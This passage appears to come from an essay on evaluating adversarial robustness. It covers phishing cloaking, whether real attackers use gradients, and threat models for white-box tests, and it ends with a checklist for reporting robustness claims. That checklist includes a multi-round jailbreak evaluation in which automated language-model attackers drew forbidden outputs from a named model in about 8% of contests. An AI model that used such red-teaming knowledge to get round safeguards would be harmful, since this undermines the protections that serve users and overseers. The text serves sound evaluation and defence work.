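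Later field evidence is sparse but mostly points the same way. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. They had to build a tool to get past cloaking, in which a site hides its real content from automated scanners. Cloaking keeps the malicious page away from the detector, so the attacker doesn't need an adversarial example. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues to say that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection, but it adds no new cases.

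This evidence leaves out any attack that fooled everyone. Boulila and colleagues studied only emails that recipients had recognised and reported, and the sample of uncertain phishing pages has the same gap. Apruzzese and colleagues admit at the end of their presentation that they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

Gradient tests are still useful even though attackers in the field work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to this objection by noting that an attacker could choose changes at random and keep the best. A gradient lets the tester quickly find weaknesses that such an attacker might reach more slowly. The effort an attack requires is also changing. The automated attackers in *Adaptive Adversaries* were ordinary commercial models that saw only replies and verdicts, and a contest took under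 seven minutes on average, so a threat model based on what phishing gangs did in 2022 may already be too mild.

The comparison with bridges is imperfect, because a bridge that can carry five times its usual traffic may still fail in a high wind. The standard white-box test gives the attacker far more access than most real attackers have but permits far fewer inputs, so its safety margin covers only access. The cropped and blurred phishing pages lay outside any small norm ball, so field evidence seems to support widening the set of permitted inputs more than denying testers access to gradients. If a model's weights are public or its failure could be catastrophic, it makes sense to allow the attacker both extensive access and a wide range of inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues are still right that a defence which stops only poorly informed attackers can be worth having, as long as its designers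 describe it that way.

### What a robustness claim must state

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a list of details for jailbreak tests. With some additions for images and for defences, a reader needs to know:

- **The system:** the model's version, any filters around it, how random its answers are, and whether it remembers or blocks earlier attempts.
- **The attacker's access:** weights, scores, labels or nothing, plus any surrogate models, training data or knowledge of the defence.
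- **The permitted inputs:** the norm and its limit, the list of transformations, or any input at all.
- **The effort:** queries, attempts per target, computing time and hours of human work, and the rule for stopping.
- **The attack:** whether the attackers designed it for this defence, and whether its success was still rising when they stopped.
- **The rule for success:** who or what judged, how often that judge agrees with people, and whether one success in many attempts counts.
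- **The comparison:** results for the same system without the defence and for unaltered inputs with the same number of attempts, along with the accuracy or usefulness that the defence costs.
- **The sample:** how many images or requests, how the testers chose them, and the margin of error.

A robustness claim is more useful to a reader when it includes the test conditions, nearly all of which are missing from "Claude Opus 4.6 resists 92% of attacks". In this test, the model produced a forbidden output in 25 of 315 contests (7.9%, with a 95% interval of 5.4% to 11.5%) over 21 selected scenarios. The attackers were three named language models that saw every reply and verdict and had up to 15 rounds. The defender started each round without memory, and a program judged the output, mainly by checking particular fields.
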